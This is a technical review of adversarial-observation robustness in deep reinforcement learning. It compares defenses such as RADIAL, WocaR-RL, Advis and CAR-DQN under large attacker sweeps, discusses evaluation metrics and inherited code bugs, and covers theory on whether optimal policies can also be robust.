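RADIAL, WocaR-RL and Advis train on undisturbed episodes. They use convex relaxation to bound how much a false reading could change the agent's actions, but differ in how they use those bounds.

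RADIAL changes the PPO loss. That loss weights each recorded action by its advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's average. RADIAL computes the same loss assuming that an attacker makes every good action as unlikely, and every bad action as likely, as the bounds permit.

Suppose the policy draws an action from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the recorded action was 0.5. Suppose also that a false reading can move the mean anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. If the action was good, RADIAL moves the mean to −0.3, as far from the action as possible, which multiplies the action's probability density by 0.82. If the action was bad, RADIAL moves the mean to 0.3, which multiplies the density by 1.11. The calculation treats each step separately and ignores where the wrong actions would take the agent later.

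WocaR-RL does look ahead. It trains an extra network $\underline{Q}$ to estimate the return after an action if an attacker controls the readings from then on. The training target is

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})}\underline{Q}(s_{t+1},\hat a)$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s)$ is the set of actions that some permitted false reading could trigger in state $s$. The minimum takes the place of a trained attacker. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high $\underline{Q}$. The full method also includes the SA-Reg penalty, with extra weight on states where a wrong action would be costly.

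*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) supports this kind of shortcut. It proves that when an attacker is penalized for its perturbations, the attacker's value function is the agent's worst-case value function with the sign reversed, so a developer who has learned one does not need to learn the other.

Advis needs no extra network. It takes RADIAL's pessimistic action probabilities, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, and uses importance sampling to estimate what the agent would earn under them. Importance sampling reuses episodes from one policy to estimate the return of another, by giving more weight to episodes that the other policy would have produced more often. Over $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$, the basic estimate is

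$$\hat J(\pi^{\text{wc}})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\prod_{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right]R_i$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the episodes. Training then either raises this estimate or narrows the gap between it and the nominal return.

The weights multiply from step to step, so they quickly become extreme. Ten steps at 0.82 give a weight of about 0.14, and a hundred give a weight close to zero. To limit this, Andam and colleagues use short stretches of each episode and increase the budget gradually during training. The variants that worked best also divide the weights by their total.

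Andam and colleagues call the result an unbiased or consistent estimate of worst-case performance, but that is true only for the pessimistic probabilities, which may not match any real attack. These probabilities combine the worst value for each action separately, whereas an attacker must choose one false reading that affects all actions at once. RADIAL also decides which actions are good based on their value when there is no attack.

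### 776 settings, three times each

Every agent in both evaluations used a small network with two layers of 64 units and trained for 2 million steps. Andam and colleagues then ran three kinds of attack against each agent. Robust Sarsa fits a value estimate and follows its gradient. SA-RL trains an attacker to choose false readings. PA-AD trains an attacker to choose harmful actions, then searches for readings that cause them.

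| Attack | Settings varied | Combinations | Attackers with 3 seeds | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | learning rate, weight of the smoothness term, update rate of the target network | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | two learning rates, exploration bonus, initial randomness, how the output stays within budget | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | two learning rates, exploration bonus, activation function, size limit on updates | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |

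Testing one defense on one task takes 2,328 attackers and about 1,382 CPU-hours. Earlier papers used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. Andam and colleagues' grids contain 776 configurations, each trained with three random seeds, although they write that all 2,328 attackers have different configurations. Repeating a configuration is still useful because it can produce a strong attacker in one run and a weak one in the next. The second evaluation covered eight methods on three tasks and took about 33,000 CPU-hours, or nearly four years on a single processor core, not counting the attacks used to choose which agents to report.

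### Do strong settings transfer?

A cheaper approach would be to find good attacker settings once and use them against every defense. Andam and colleagues tested this by running the 432 PA-AD settings against six defenses and taking the most damaging 5% for each, about 22 settings. They compared these sets by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

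$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical sets score 1, and two sets of 22 that share four settings score 4/40, or 0.1. Two sets drawn at random would share about one setting. The measured similarities were low, so a tester who tuned PA-AD on one defense and reused the settings on another would mostly miss the settings that do the most damage there.

The test does not measure how much damage the tester would lose. If a hundred settings were almost equally strong against a defense, which of them reached the top 5% would be a matter of chance, and the sets could differ with little effect on the damage. Comparing repeated runs against the same defense would show how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

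Andam and colleagues also tested whether a random search could replace the full grid. They trained Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA agents using 7, 14, 28 or 56 settings drawn at random from the same ranges. None found an attack stronger than the best from the grid's 144 settings, but the larger searches came close. This is expected, because if 5% of settings are very strong, seven random draws have a 30% chance of including one, and 56 draws have a 94% chance. A tester with less computing power could therefore get most of the benefit from a few dozen settings per attack, at least for Robust Sarsa.

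### Averages hide collapses

Each agent has thousands of returns under attack, so which defense ranks first can depend on how those returns are summarized. When Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers, an agent that collapsed under some of them had the highest mean and median returns, ahead of the agent that never collapsed.

They recommend the minimum, together with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average return against the most damaging fraction $\alpha$ of the attackers. Suppose two agents each face the same 100 attackers. Agent A gets a return of 4,000 against 95 of them and 200 against the other five, while agent B gets 3,000 against all of them.

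| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,810 | 3,000 |
| Median | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 200 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 200 | 3,000 |

The two agents tie when CVaR covers the worst 19% of attackers, and agent A leads when it covers a larger share. Andam and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ according to how much harm a rare failure would do.

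But CVaR depends on which attackers the tester includes and, unlike the minimum, can rise when more are added. Adding 100 useless attackers to the example would raise agent A's CVaR at 5% from 200 to 2,100, although the agent would be just as easy to break.

Andam and colleagues also average within each attack. They ran every attacker for 1,000 episodes and report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters before averaging. An attacker that ruined one episode in five would barely affect the score. The measure can also make an agent look worse than it is. SA-PPO's lowest score on Walker2d is 401, with a standard deviation of 2,097 between episodes. Returns on this task rarely fall far below zero, so some episodes must still have gone well, and the ordinary mean was probably much higher than 401.

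### What the attackers left

The table gives each agent's nominal return, followed by the lowest of its scores against all the attackers.

| Defense | HalfCheetah (budget 0.15) | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
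| WocaR-RL without SA-Reg | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Advis has the highest attacked return on all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, however, it leads RADIAL by only 83 points, while both agents' returns vary by more than 500 points between episodes. On Walker2d, its lead over SA-PPO comes from a small number of very effective attackers. Advis is ahead when CVaR covers the worst 2% or less, and SA-PPO is ahead from there up to 10%, the largest share Andam and colleagues examined.

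Advis's lead also depends on the attack budget and the learning algorithm. When Andam and colleagues raised the budget on Hopper from 0.075 to 0.1 and used only the Robust Sarsa attack, Advis scored 1,116 and SA-PPO 1,079. When A3C replaced PPO as the learning algorithm, the two defenses were four points apart on Hopper, although Advis led clearly on the other two tasks.

Robust Sarsa, which is the oldest of the three attacks and needs the least computing time, did the most damage in 10 of the 18 combinations of defense and task. SA-RL did the most in seven and PA-AD in one, even though PA-AD used two thirds of the computing time. This reverses the order that PA-AD's developers found on most tasks in 2021. A tester who ran only PA-AD, the newest attack, would have badly misjudged some agents. PA-ATLA, which trains against PA-AD, kept 3,737 points on Walker2d under that attack and 4,701 under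 SA-RL, but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa.

### Putting the penalty back

WocaR-RL's −89 on HalfCheetah is the most dramatic result, but it comes from a modified version of the published method. Andam and colleagues removed the SA-Reg penalty from every defense except SA-PPO to isolate what each defense contributes, and WocaR-RL normally includes a weighted version of that penalty. In the second evaluation, they added the penalty to WocaR-RL and RADIAL and also tested three new methods called RaC, which treat robustness as a constraint and adjust the penalty's weight during training. The scores below are again the lowest across all attackers.

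| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO (SA-Reg alone) | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |

On HalfCheetah, SA-Reg accounts for most of WocaR-RL's recovery, since it reached 3,796 alone and WocaR-RL added about 600. On Hopper, the combination did no better than SA-Reg alone. Walker2d is the only task that clearly required both methods, which scored 401 and 185 points separately and 4,444 together.

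With SA-Reg added, WocaR-RL and RADIAL both overtake Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, on Walker2d by 2,289 and 1,822 points respectively. Advis keeps its lead on Hopper. The two evaluations are comparable because they use the same attacker grids and report identical scores for the methods they share. These tests don't show how Advis would do with SA-Reg, because Andam and colleagues ran it only without the penalty.

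Andam and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the combinations. Let $J(\pi)$ be the agent's expected discounted return without an attack, $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ its return under the strongest attacker, and $D$ the average total variation distance between its normal and attacked action probabilities. For RADIAL they proved that

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^{\pi}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

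where the expectation covers the states the agent normally visits and the actions it takes there under attack. The first term on the right is the harm that wrong actions do in familiar states, which is what RADIAL's loss measures. The second limits the harm from ending up in unfamiliar states, and SA-Reg reduces it by keeping $D$ small. This is a good reason to use the two together.

The matching result for WocaR-RL is much weaker. With $A_{\text{wc}}$ as the advantage of an action when the attacker stays active afterwards, it reads

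$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big]+\frac{4\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the gap on the left, by a standard identity that Andam and colleagues use in another of their proofs. Moving it to the left side and dividing by two gives exactly the SA-Reg bound. The inequality is true, but it contains no information about WocaR-RL, so only the experiments support that combination.

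### How the reported agents were chosen

Andam and colleagues compare their own methods with rival methods that they reimplemented and tuned. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain WocaR-RL's collapse, since they list 324 combinations of training settings for it and at most 72 for SA-PPO. Other differences favored their own method, Advis. It collected data from five simulations at once and the others from two, which gave it larger training batches. ATLA ran without the memory and the smoothness penalty that made it strong in 2021, and it trained for 2 million steps instead of the original 5 million.

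A more serious problem is that Andam and colleagues used the same attacks to select agents and to score them. For each method, they trained many agents, discarded those with poor nominal returns, screened the rest with 20 or 40 attackers, ran the full set of attackers on those that passed, and reported the agent that did best. The lowest score is still informative about that agent, but the procedure favors agents whose attackers happened to train badly and does not show what a typical training run would produce. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 agents in 2021.

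The RaC methods' scores can depend heavily on their tolerance setting, which is the share of return that the developer is willing to lose under attack. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 888 under Robust Sarsa with a tolerance of 10% and 4,681 with 20%. For RaC-SA, the main results use the tolerance that did best under Robust Sarsa in each environment: 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d. A developer facing an unknown attacker could not choose the tolerance this way. Setting aside some attackers for the final score would give a fairer figure.

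Neither main table includes an undefended PPO agent. Four of the six defenses in the Advis evaluation scored below 550 points on Walker2d, and without that baseline we can't tell whether they protected the agent at all. The undefended Walker2d agent from 2021 scored 1,086 points under SA-RL, but it was tested in an older version of the simulator and against far fewer attackers.

The sweep also lacks adaptive attacks in the sense Tramèr and colleagues meant. It tunes three existing attacks very thoroughly, but none exploits anything specific to RADIAL, WocaR-RL or Advis. An attack designed for one of these defenses could lower that defense's score further.

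### Errors passed on through shared code

Researchers in this field often build a new defense on the code of an older one. WocaR-RL's code extends ATLA's, which extends SA-PPO's, and Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the original that the later versions inherited. It affects SGLD, the noisy gradient search for the reading that changes the agent's action most. The correct update is

$$\hat s\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}\left[\hat s+\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{R}(\hat s)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\zeta\right]$$

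where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{R}$ the penalty, $\beta$ a constant and $\zeta$ random noise. The code multiplies the noise by $\eta$ a second time. At HalfCheetah's full budget of 0.15, divided into ten steps, $\eta$ is 0.015 and the noise is 67 times too small. Early in training, when the budget is a tenth of that, it is 667 times too small.

Without enough noise, the search stays close to the true reading and finds almost no change in the agent's action, so the penalty is close to zero. The SGLD agents of 2020 still kept far more return under attack than undefended ones. If they came from this code, the search must have worked well enough later in training. Andam and colleagues suggest power iteration instead, which starts from a random direction. In their tests, one step of power iteration came closer to the convex-relaxation bound than ten steps of SGLD.

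They also found differences between the defenses' papers and code. RADIAL's code optimizes a different loss from the published one. WocaR-RL's code leaves out the weights for important states and assumes a perturbation of 0.01 on every task, although the budget on HalfCheetah is 0.15. ATLA's code trains the agent at full attack strength from the start, while Andam and colleagues increase the strength gradually, which they consider important for training to succeed. Their new library, advrl, follows the papers more closely and adds changes such as this gradual increase. Its scores are therefore for corrected and modified versions of the defenses, which may do better or worse than the agents their developers tested.

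### Other recent tests of attack strength

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker called STAR to select which parts of an observation to disturb most. On two simulated four-legged robots, STAR cut the reward by 34% and 45%, compared with 28% and 38% for the best gradient attack they tested at the same budgets. The gradient attacks were all variants of FGSM and PGD. STAR concentrated its changes on the robot's orientation and front legs, while the best gradient attack spread them evenly. The comparison confirms that learning from whole episodes helps an attacker, but it doesn't include Robust Sarsa, SA-RL or PA-AD, so whether STAR is stronger than those attacks is unknown.

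Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that recent defenses for agents that see images look strong because attackers may change each pixel only slightly, which barely alters what the picture shows. Even changes of up to 15 brightness levels left the pedestrians at a simulated crosswalk where they were. Their attack, SHIFT, uses an image-generating model to produce a realistic false view, such as the same crosswalk without the pedestrians. It reduced the reward of defended agents by more than half in several environments. SHIFT is not bound by the pixel limit that most of these defenses assume, so it exposes a gap in their threat model but does not disprove their results within that limit.

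*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 robust algorithms against a wider range of disturbances, under 273 configurations that include sensor errors, altered physics and delays. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The benchmark includes ATLA with and without the smoothness penalty but not RADIAL, WocaR-RL or Advis, so it offers no independent check on how those three rank.

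## Whether an optimal policy can also be robust

Some defended agents, such as SA-PPO on HalfCheetah in 2021, earned less reward than ordinary agents when nobody attacked them. Imperfect training could explain the loss, or robustness could conflict with return without an attack even for a perfectly trained agent. Theoretical results seem to contradict each other. Papers from 2006 and 2020 describe small problems in which no policy is best both with and without an adversary, while papers from 2024 and 2025 prove that, under one assumption, the same policy is best in both cases.

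### Uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, studied a decision-maker who has a best guess of the environment's parameters and knows a range that contains the true values. Each policy $\pi$ has a return $P(\pi)$ under the best guess and a return $R(\pi)$ under the least favorable values in the range. The decision-maker maximizes a weighted sum of the two:

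$$\lambda P(\pi)+(1-\lambda)R(\pi),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

The main result covers uncertain rewards with known transition probabilities. Xu and Mannor turned the problem into a linear program whose objective depends on $\lambda$. A variant of the simplex algorithm solves it for every $\lambda$ in one pass, which gives the whole curve of best trade-offs. A developer can use the curve to decide how much nominal return to give up for robustness.

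The theorem allows one policy to be best in both the expected and the worst case, and the curve then shrinks to a point. The paper's machine-maintenance example does have a tradeoff. At each stage, the operator either replaces a machine at a known cost or keeps running it, which becomes more expensive and less predictable as the machine ages. The policy with the lowest nominal cost had an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy had costs of 18.76 and 25.68, so choosing it raised the expected cost by about 12% and lowered the worst-case cost by about 12%.

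For uncertain dynamics, Xu and Mannor gave only a counterexample. An episode enters branch A or branch B with equal probability. Under the best-guess dynamics, branch A gives the agent a reward of 10 without requiring a decision, but in the worst case it leads to a state X. Branch B always leads to X. In X, a safe action gives a reward of 5, while a risky action gives 8 under the best-guess dynamics and 4 in the worst case.

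Suppose the agent gives the nominal and worst-case returns equal weight. After branch B, the risky action averages 6 and the safe one 5, so the agent should take the risky action. After branch A, the agent would never reach X under the best guess, so its choice there affects only the worst-case return, for which the safe action is better. The best action at X therefore depends on how the agent got there. An agent that remembers its route scores 6.75 on the weighted sum, while the best agent without memory scores 6.5. Xu and Mannor concluded that finding the best compromise may be intractable when the dynamics are uncertain, because the number of possible histories grows quickly.

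In the same example, no policy can achieve both the highest nominal return and the highest worst-case return, however well it is trained. A policy must take the risky action after branch B to reach the highest possible nominal return of 9, but this limits its worst-case return to 4.5. To reach the highest possible worst-case return of 5, it must take the safe action after both branches, which limits its nominal return to 7.5.

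Maximizing only the worst-case return is easier. If the adversary chooses the parameters of each state independently, the agent can work backward from the last step and needs no memory. Memory matters again when the adversary has a limited number of moves. In one such model in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the best decision in a state can depend on how many times the adversary has already changed the transition probabilities, but the agent needs to remember only that number.

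The agent sees the true state in all these problems. An adversary that falsifies observations can make optimality and robustness conflict even when the dynamics and rewards are fully known.

### Three states and two actions

Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a problem that has three states, S1, S2 and S3. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next one, and S3 leads back to S1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other.

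Without an adversary, the best policy moves out of S1 and stays in S2 and S3. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is $1/(1-0.99)=100$ from every state. The adversary can reduce this to zero by reporting S1 as S2, and S2 and S3 as S1. The agent then stays in S1, where only moving earns a reward, and moves when it is in S2 or S3, where only staying does.

An agent that ignores its observations and flips a fair coin earns a reward half the time, with or without the adversary, and its value is 50 from every state. This is an extreme case of the total-variation bound because false readings do not change the agent's action probabilities.

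| Policy | From S1, worst case | From S2, worst case | From S3, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

There are eight deterministic policies without memory. Six of them stay in some states and move in others, and the adversary can reduce all six to zero the same way it does the optimal policy. Of the other two, the one that always stays earns nothing from S1, and the one that always moves earns less than the fair coin from every state. So no deterministic policy matches or beats the fair coin in all three states. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always matches or beats any random one.

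Zhang and colleagues used the same example to prove that an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy, that is, no policy that is best from every state under its own worst adversary. Such a policy would need a value of 100 from S2 and S3, so it would have to stay with certainty when it reads S2 or S3. If it ever moved on reading S1, the adversary could lower the values of S2 and S3 by reporting them as S1. The policy would therefore always have to stay. But always staying earns nothing from S1, where the coin earns 50.

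The fair coin is a convenient counterexample, but an agent that stays with probability 0.9 in every state does better from all three, as the last row of the table shows. From S1, no policy without memory can guarantee more than about 60.7, because the adversary can show the agent the same reading at every step, which forces it to use the same probabilities in every state.

The theorem also matters less in practice because a developer rarely needs one policy that is best from every starting point. In any finite problem with a fixed distribution of starting states, at least one policy without memory achieves the highest worst-case return possible without memory. If the agent starts in each state equally often, for example, always staying is best and earns 66.7 on average. Robustness still conflicts with nominal return, because always staying has a nominal return of 66.7 instead of 100.

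In this example, a policy with memory can be both nearly optimal and robust. Suppose the agent can observe its rewards, which the adversary does not alter. It can stay once, and if that earns nothing, it can conclude that it was in S1, move once and then stay from then on. This strategy earns 99 from S1 and 100 from S2 and S3, whatever readings the adversary shows. Both theorems concern policies that depend only on the current reading, and Zhang and colleagues suggested policies with memory for further work.

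### When a false reading leaves the best action unchanged

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argued that problems like this one are exceptional. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. Their consistency assumption is that every permitted reading $\hat s$ has the same optimal actions as the true state:

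$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\qquad\text{for all } s \text{ and all } \hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)$$

Under this assumption, the policy with the highest nominal return is also the most robust. An attacked agent behaves like some other policy in the ordinary problem, so its return cannot exceed the optimal nominal return. The optimal policy achieves exactly that return under every attack, because each false reading still leads it to an optimal action. It is therefore best from every state, and it needs neither randomness nor memory.

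The published proof uses a modified Bellman equation, in which the agent picks the action that looks best at the false reading but receives the value of that action in the true state:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s,a')\big)\Big]$$

When $Q=Q^*$ and the assumption holds, the minimum has no effect and the equation reduces to the ordinary one, which $Q^*$ satisfies. Solving the equation by applying $\mathcal{T}$ repeatedly is harder, because each application can push two estimates further apart. Li and colleagues proved that this process still ends within $2\gamma\epsilon L/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$ if rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state, where $L$ measures how quickly the values can change. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is $198\epsilon L$.

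*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, replaces the assumption about the environment with a limit on the adversary. In its intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP), the adversary may report only states with the same optimal actions as the true one. This makes the theorem true almost by definition, since such an adversary cannot mislead an agent that always acts optimally. The result matters in practice only if the reports this limit excludes are as rare as Li and colleagues say, so that the ISA-MDP closely approximates the SA-MDP.

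The theorems of 2020 and 2024 do not contradict each other. The three-state problem violates the consistency assumption, because the agent should move in S1 and stay in S2, and the adversary can report either state as the other. If the adversary could only swap S2 and S3, the optimal policy would keep its value of 100. The consistency theorem does not apply to the conflict Xu and Mannor describe, because their agent always sees the true state.

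The consistency assumption also affects how hard a robust policy is to compute. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models defense as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker responds. When the attacker can falsify observations, even an approximately optimal defense is NP-hard to find, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Without such attacks, the best defense that ignores history can be computed efficiently. Under the consistency assumption, false observations add no difficulty, because the developer can solve the ordinary problem. In a small, finite problem, the developer can check the assumption by computing $Q^*$ and comparing the best actions for every pair of states that the attacker can make the agent confuse.

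### Near a decision boundary

Nobody can compute $Q^*$ exactly for an Atari game or a simulated robot, so how often the assumption fails there has to be estimated from theory. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that it can fail only in states that lie within the attack budget of a point where optimal actions tie or $Q^*$ jumps suddenly. They estimate that these make up roughly $\epsilon^d$ of all states, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in an observation. For images and most robots, that share would be negligible.

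Their proof supports this estimate only when the number of tied states is finite. Ties between two actions usually form a continuous boundary, such as the line between positions where a driver should turn left and those where they should turn right. Far more states lie near a boundary than near a few isolated points. With ten coordinates that each run from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.1, an isolated tie puts about one state in ten million at risk, while a boundary halfway along one coordinate puts one in five at risk.

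If the states form one connected region, the assumption cannot hold everywhere unless the same actions are optimal everywhere. On any path from a state where moving left is best to one where moving right is best, the best action must change somewhere. However small its budget, the adversary can report a state just before that change as one just after it.

This argument need not apply to Atari games, because their screens do not form a connected region. When the ball in Pong moves, some pixels usually change by much more than 1/255, so the adversary cannot turn one real screen into another. It can only produce slightly altered images whose correct interpretation is still clear. The SHIFT attack of 2025 avoids this limit by replacing the whole scene, and the consistency assumption does not protect against it.

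A robot's joint angles and the forces it can apply both vary continuously. The best force usually changes slightly whenever the measured angles change, so the assumption, taken literally, fails almost everywhere. The proofs of Li and colleagues cover only tasks with a finite set of actions.

A wrong action near a boundary may do little harm, however. Suppose $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Let $a^*$ be the best action in the true state $s$, and $a'$ the best action at the false reading. Moving from one state to the other changes the value of each action by at most $L\epsilon$, so

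$$Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,a')\le 2L\epsilon$$

Even if an agent that follows the optimal policy makes this mistake at every step, it loses at most $2L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The loss goes to zero as the budget does, even though the assumption fails at every boundary. This is a better reason than the rarity of ties to expect an optimal policy to withstand very small perturbations. It also applies to tasks where the agent spends much of its time near a boundary. For example, a controller that balances a pole keeps it close to upright, where the best push changes direction.

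The limit on the loss no longer holds where $Q^*$ jumps. If the shortest road runs along a cliff, the policy with the highest nominal return takes it, and a small error in the reported position can send the car over the edge. A robust policy takes a longer road and gives up some nominal return. The gridworld that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2021 has the same problem near its traps.

### Small average errors and large local ones

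If the optimal policy is robust in most states, the weakness of ordinary DQN agents needs explaining, since they aim for the same policy. Li and colleagues attribute this weakness to the way training measures error. A trained network's estimate $Q$ never matches $Q^*$ exactly. Ordinary training reduces the average error, but an attacker looks for the places where the error is large.

Suppose states lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the adversary has a budget of 0.01. The network picks the wrong action only in tiny intervals of width 0.00001, spaced 0.01 apart. The agent then acts wrongly in 0.1% of states, so its nominal return barely drops. But every state lies within 0.01 of one of these intervals, so the adversary can trigger a wrong action at every step.

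The $L^p$ norm of the error is the $p$-th root of the sum, over all states and actions, of the error's size raised to the power $p$. The $L^\infty$ norm is the largest error, apart from exceptions too rare to affect any average. Li and colleagues constructed a problem in which, for every finite $p$, some estimate with an arbitrarily small $L^p$ error is open to attack in almost every state. In the same problem, a small $L^\infty$ error leaves only about $2\epsilon$ of the states open to attack, because an estimate that is off by at most $\delta$ everywhere ranks the best action first wherever that action's lead exceeds $2\delta$. The states still open to attack are near the decision boundary, so even this example violates the consistency assumption.

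The theorem shows that a vulnerable estimate can exist in one constructed problem, not that training will find one. Training also cannot measure the distance to $Q^*$, which is unknown. It can measure the Bellman error, the difference between an estimate and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With $\mathcal{T}_B$ as the ordinary Bellman operator,

$$\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert_\infty\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\lVert\mathcal{T}_BQ-Q\rVert_\infty$$

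Reducing the largest Bellman error therefore limits the largest error in the estimate, though at a discount factor of 0.99 the limit is 100 times the largest Bellman error. Li and colleagues proved that a small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee in general.

### CAR-DQN on four Atari games

The algorithm they built on this idea is the Consistent Adversarial Robust Deep Q-Network (CAR-DQN). It plays the game and stores its experience as an ordinary DQN does. For each stored step $i$ in a training batch, it computes the target $y_i$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then searches for the false reading at which the network's estimate is furthest from the target:

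$$e_i=\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s_i)}\big|y_i-Q(\hat s,a_i)\big|,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_i\frac{e^{e_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{e_j/\lambda}}\,e_i$$

The weights concentrate on the steps with the largest errors, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. When $\lambda$ is near zero, only the worst step in the batch counts, and when it is infinite, all steps count equally. The target comes from the true state because the game never visits the false one. The true state's target is a good substitute if the correct values change little within the budget. The search uses either PGD or convex relaxation.

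All the defended agents started from the same DQN, which had been trained for 6 million steps. They then trained for another 4.5 million steps at budgets that rose to 1/255. Li and colleagues tested them with PGD and with MinBest, which also tries to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The table gives each agent's nominal return, then the lower of its two returns under attack. Every agent except the undefended DQN used convex relaxation.

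| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 → −21 | 33.9 → 0 | 1,317 → 0 | 41,492 → 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 → 21 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,236 → 1,232 | 46,372 → 44,960 |
| RADIAL | 21 → 21 | 33.1 → 33.3 | 1,342 → 1,342 | 46,224 → 45,990 |
| WocaR | 21 → 21 | 30.8 → 31.0 | 1,315 → 1,312 | 43,686 → 45,636 |
| CAR-DQN | 21 → 21 | 33.2 → 33.2 | 1,350 → 1,347 | 49,398 → 47,526 |

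CAR-DQN lost at most 4% of its return under these attacks, and its nominal return matched or beat that of the undefended DQN on every game except Freeway, where it was 2% lower. These results support the claim that high nominal return and robustness are compatible at a budget of 1/255. They are weaker evidence for the theory behind CAR-DQN, because RADIAL came close on all four games without aiming for a small $L^\infty$ error. CAR-DQN's advantage was clearer with PGD as the search method. On RoadRunner, it kept 43,286 points, compared with 20,482 for SA-DQN with PGD.

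Both attacks consider one step at a time, so a learned attacker such as PA-AD might do more damage. Li and colleagues also calculated the share of frames on which no permitted perturbation could change the agent's action. For CAR-DQN this share was at least 97% on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, so even a learned attacker could change the action on few of the frames the agent visited. On RoadRunner it was only 76%. At a budget of 3/255, they could not guarantee that the action would stay the same on any frame in any of the four games, although this may be because the bounds were loose and not because the action actually changed.

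To test the role of the $L^\infty$ norm, Li and colleagues also trained agents on the $L^1$ and $L^2$ errors. These agents lost nearly all their performance under attack on Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner. But the $L^1$ version is ordinary DQN training, which does not search for false readings, so comparing it with the $L^\infty$ version changes both the norm and the search. In another test, they kept the search and varied only how much weight each step received. With all steps weighted equally, the RoadRunner agent had a nominal return of 40,890 and kept 36,740 under attack. With moderate extra weight on large errors ($\lambda=1$), the figures were 49,500 and 48,050. Counting only the worst step in each batch, which is closest to the theory, reduced them to 25,160 and 24,540. Most of the robustness therefore came from searching around each observed state, and moderate extra weight on large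 errors improved it further.

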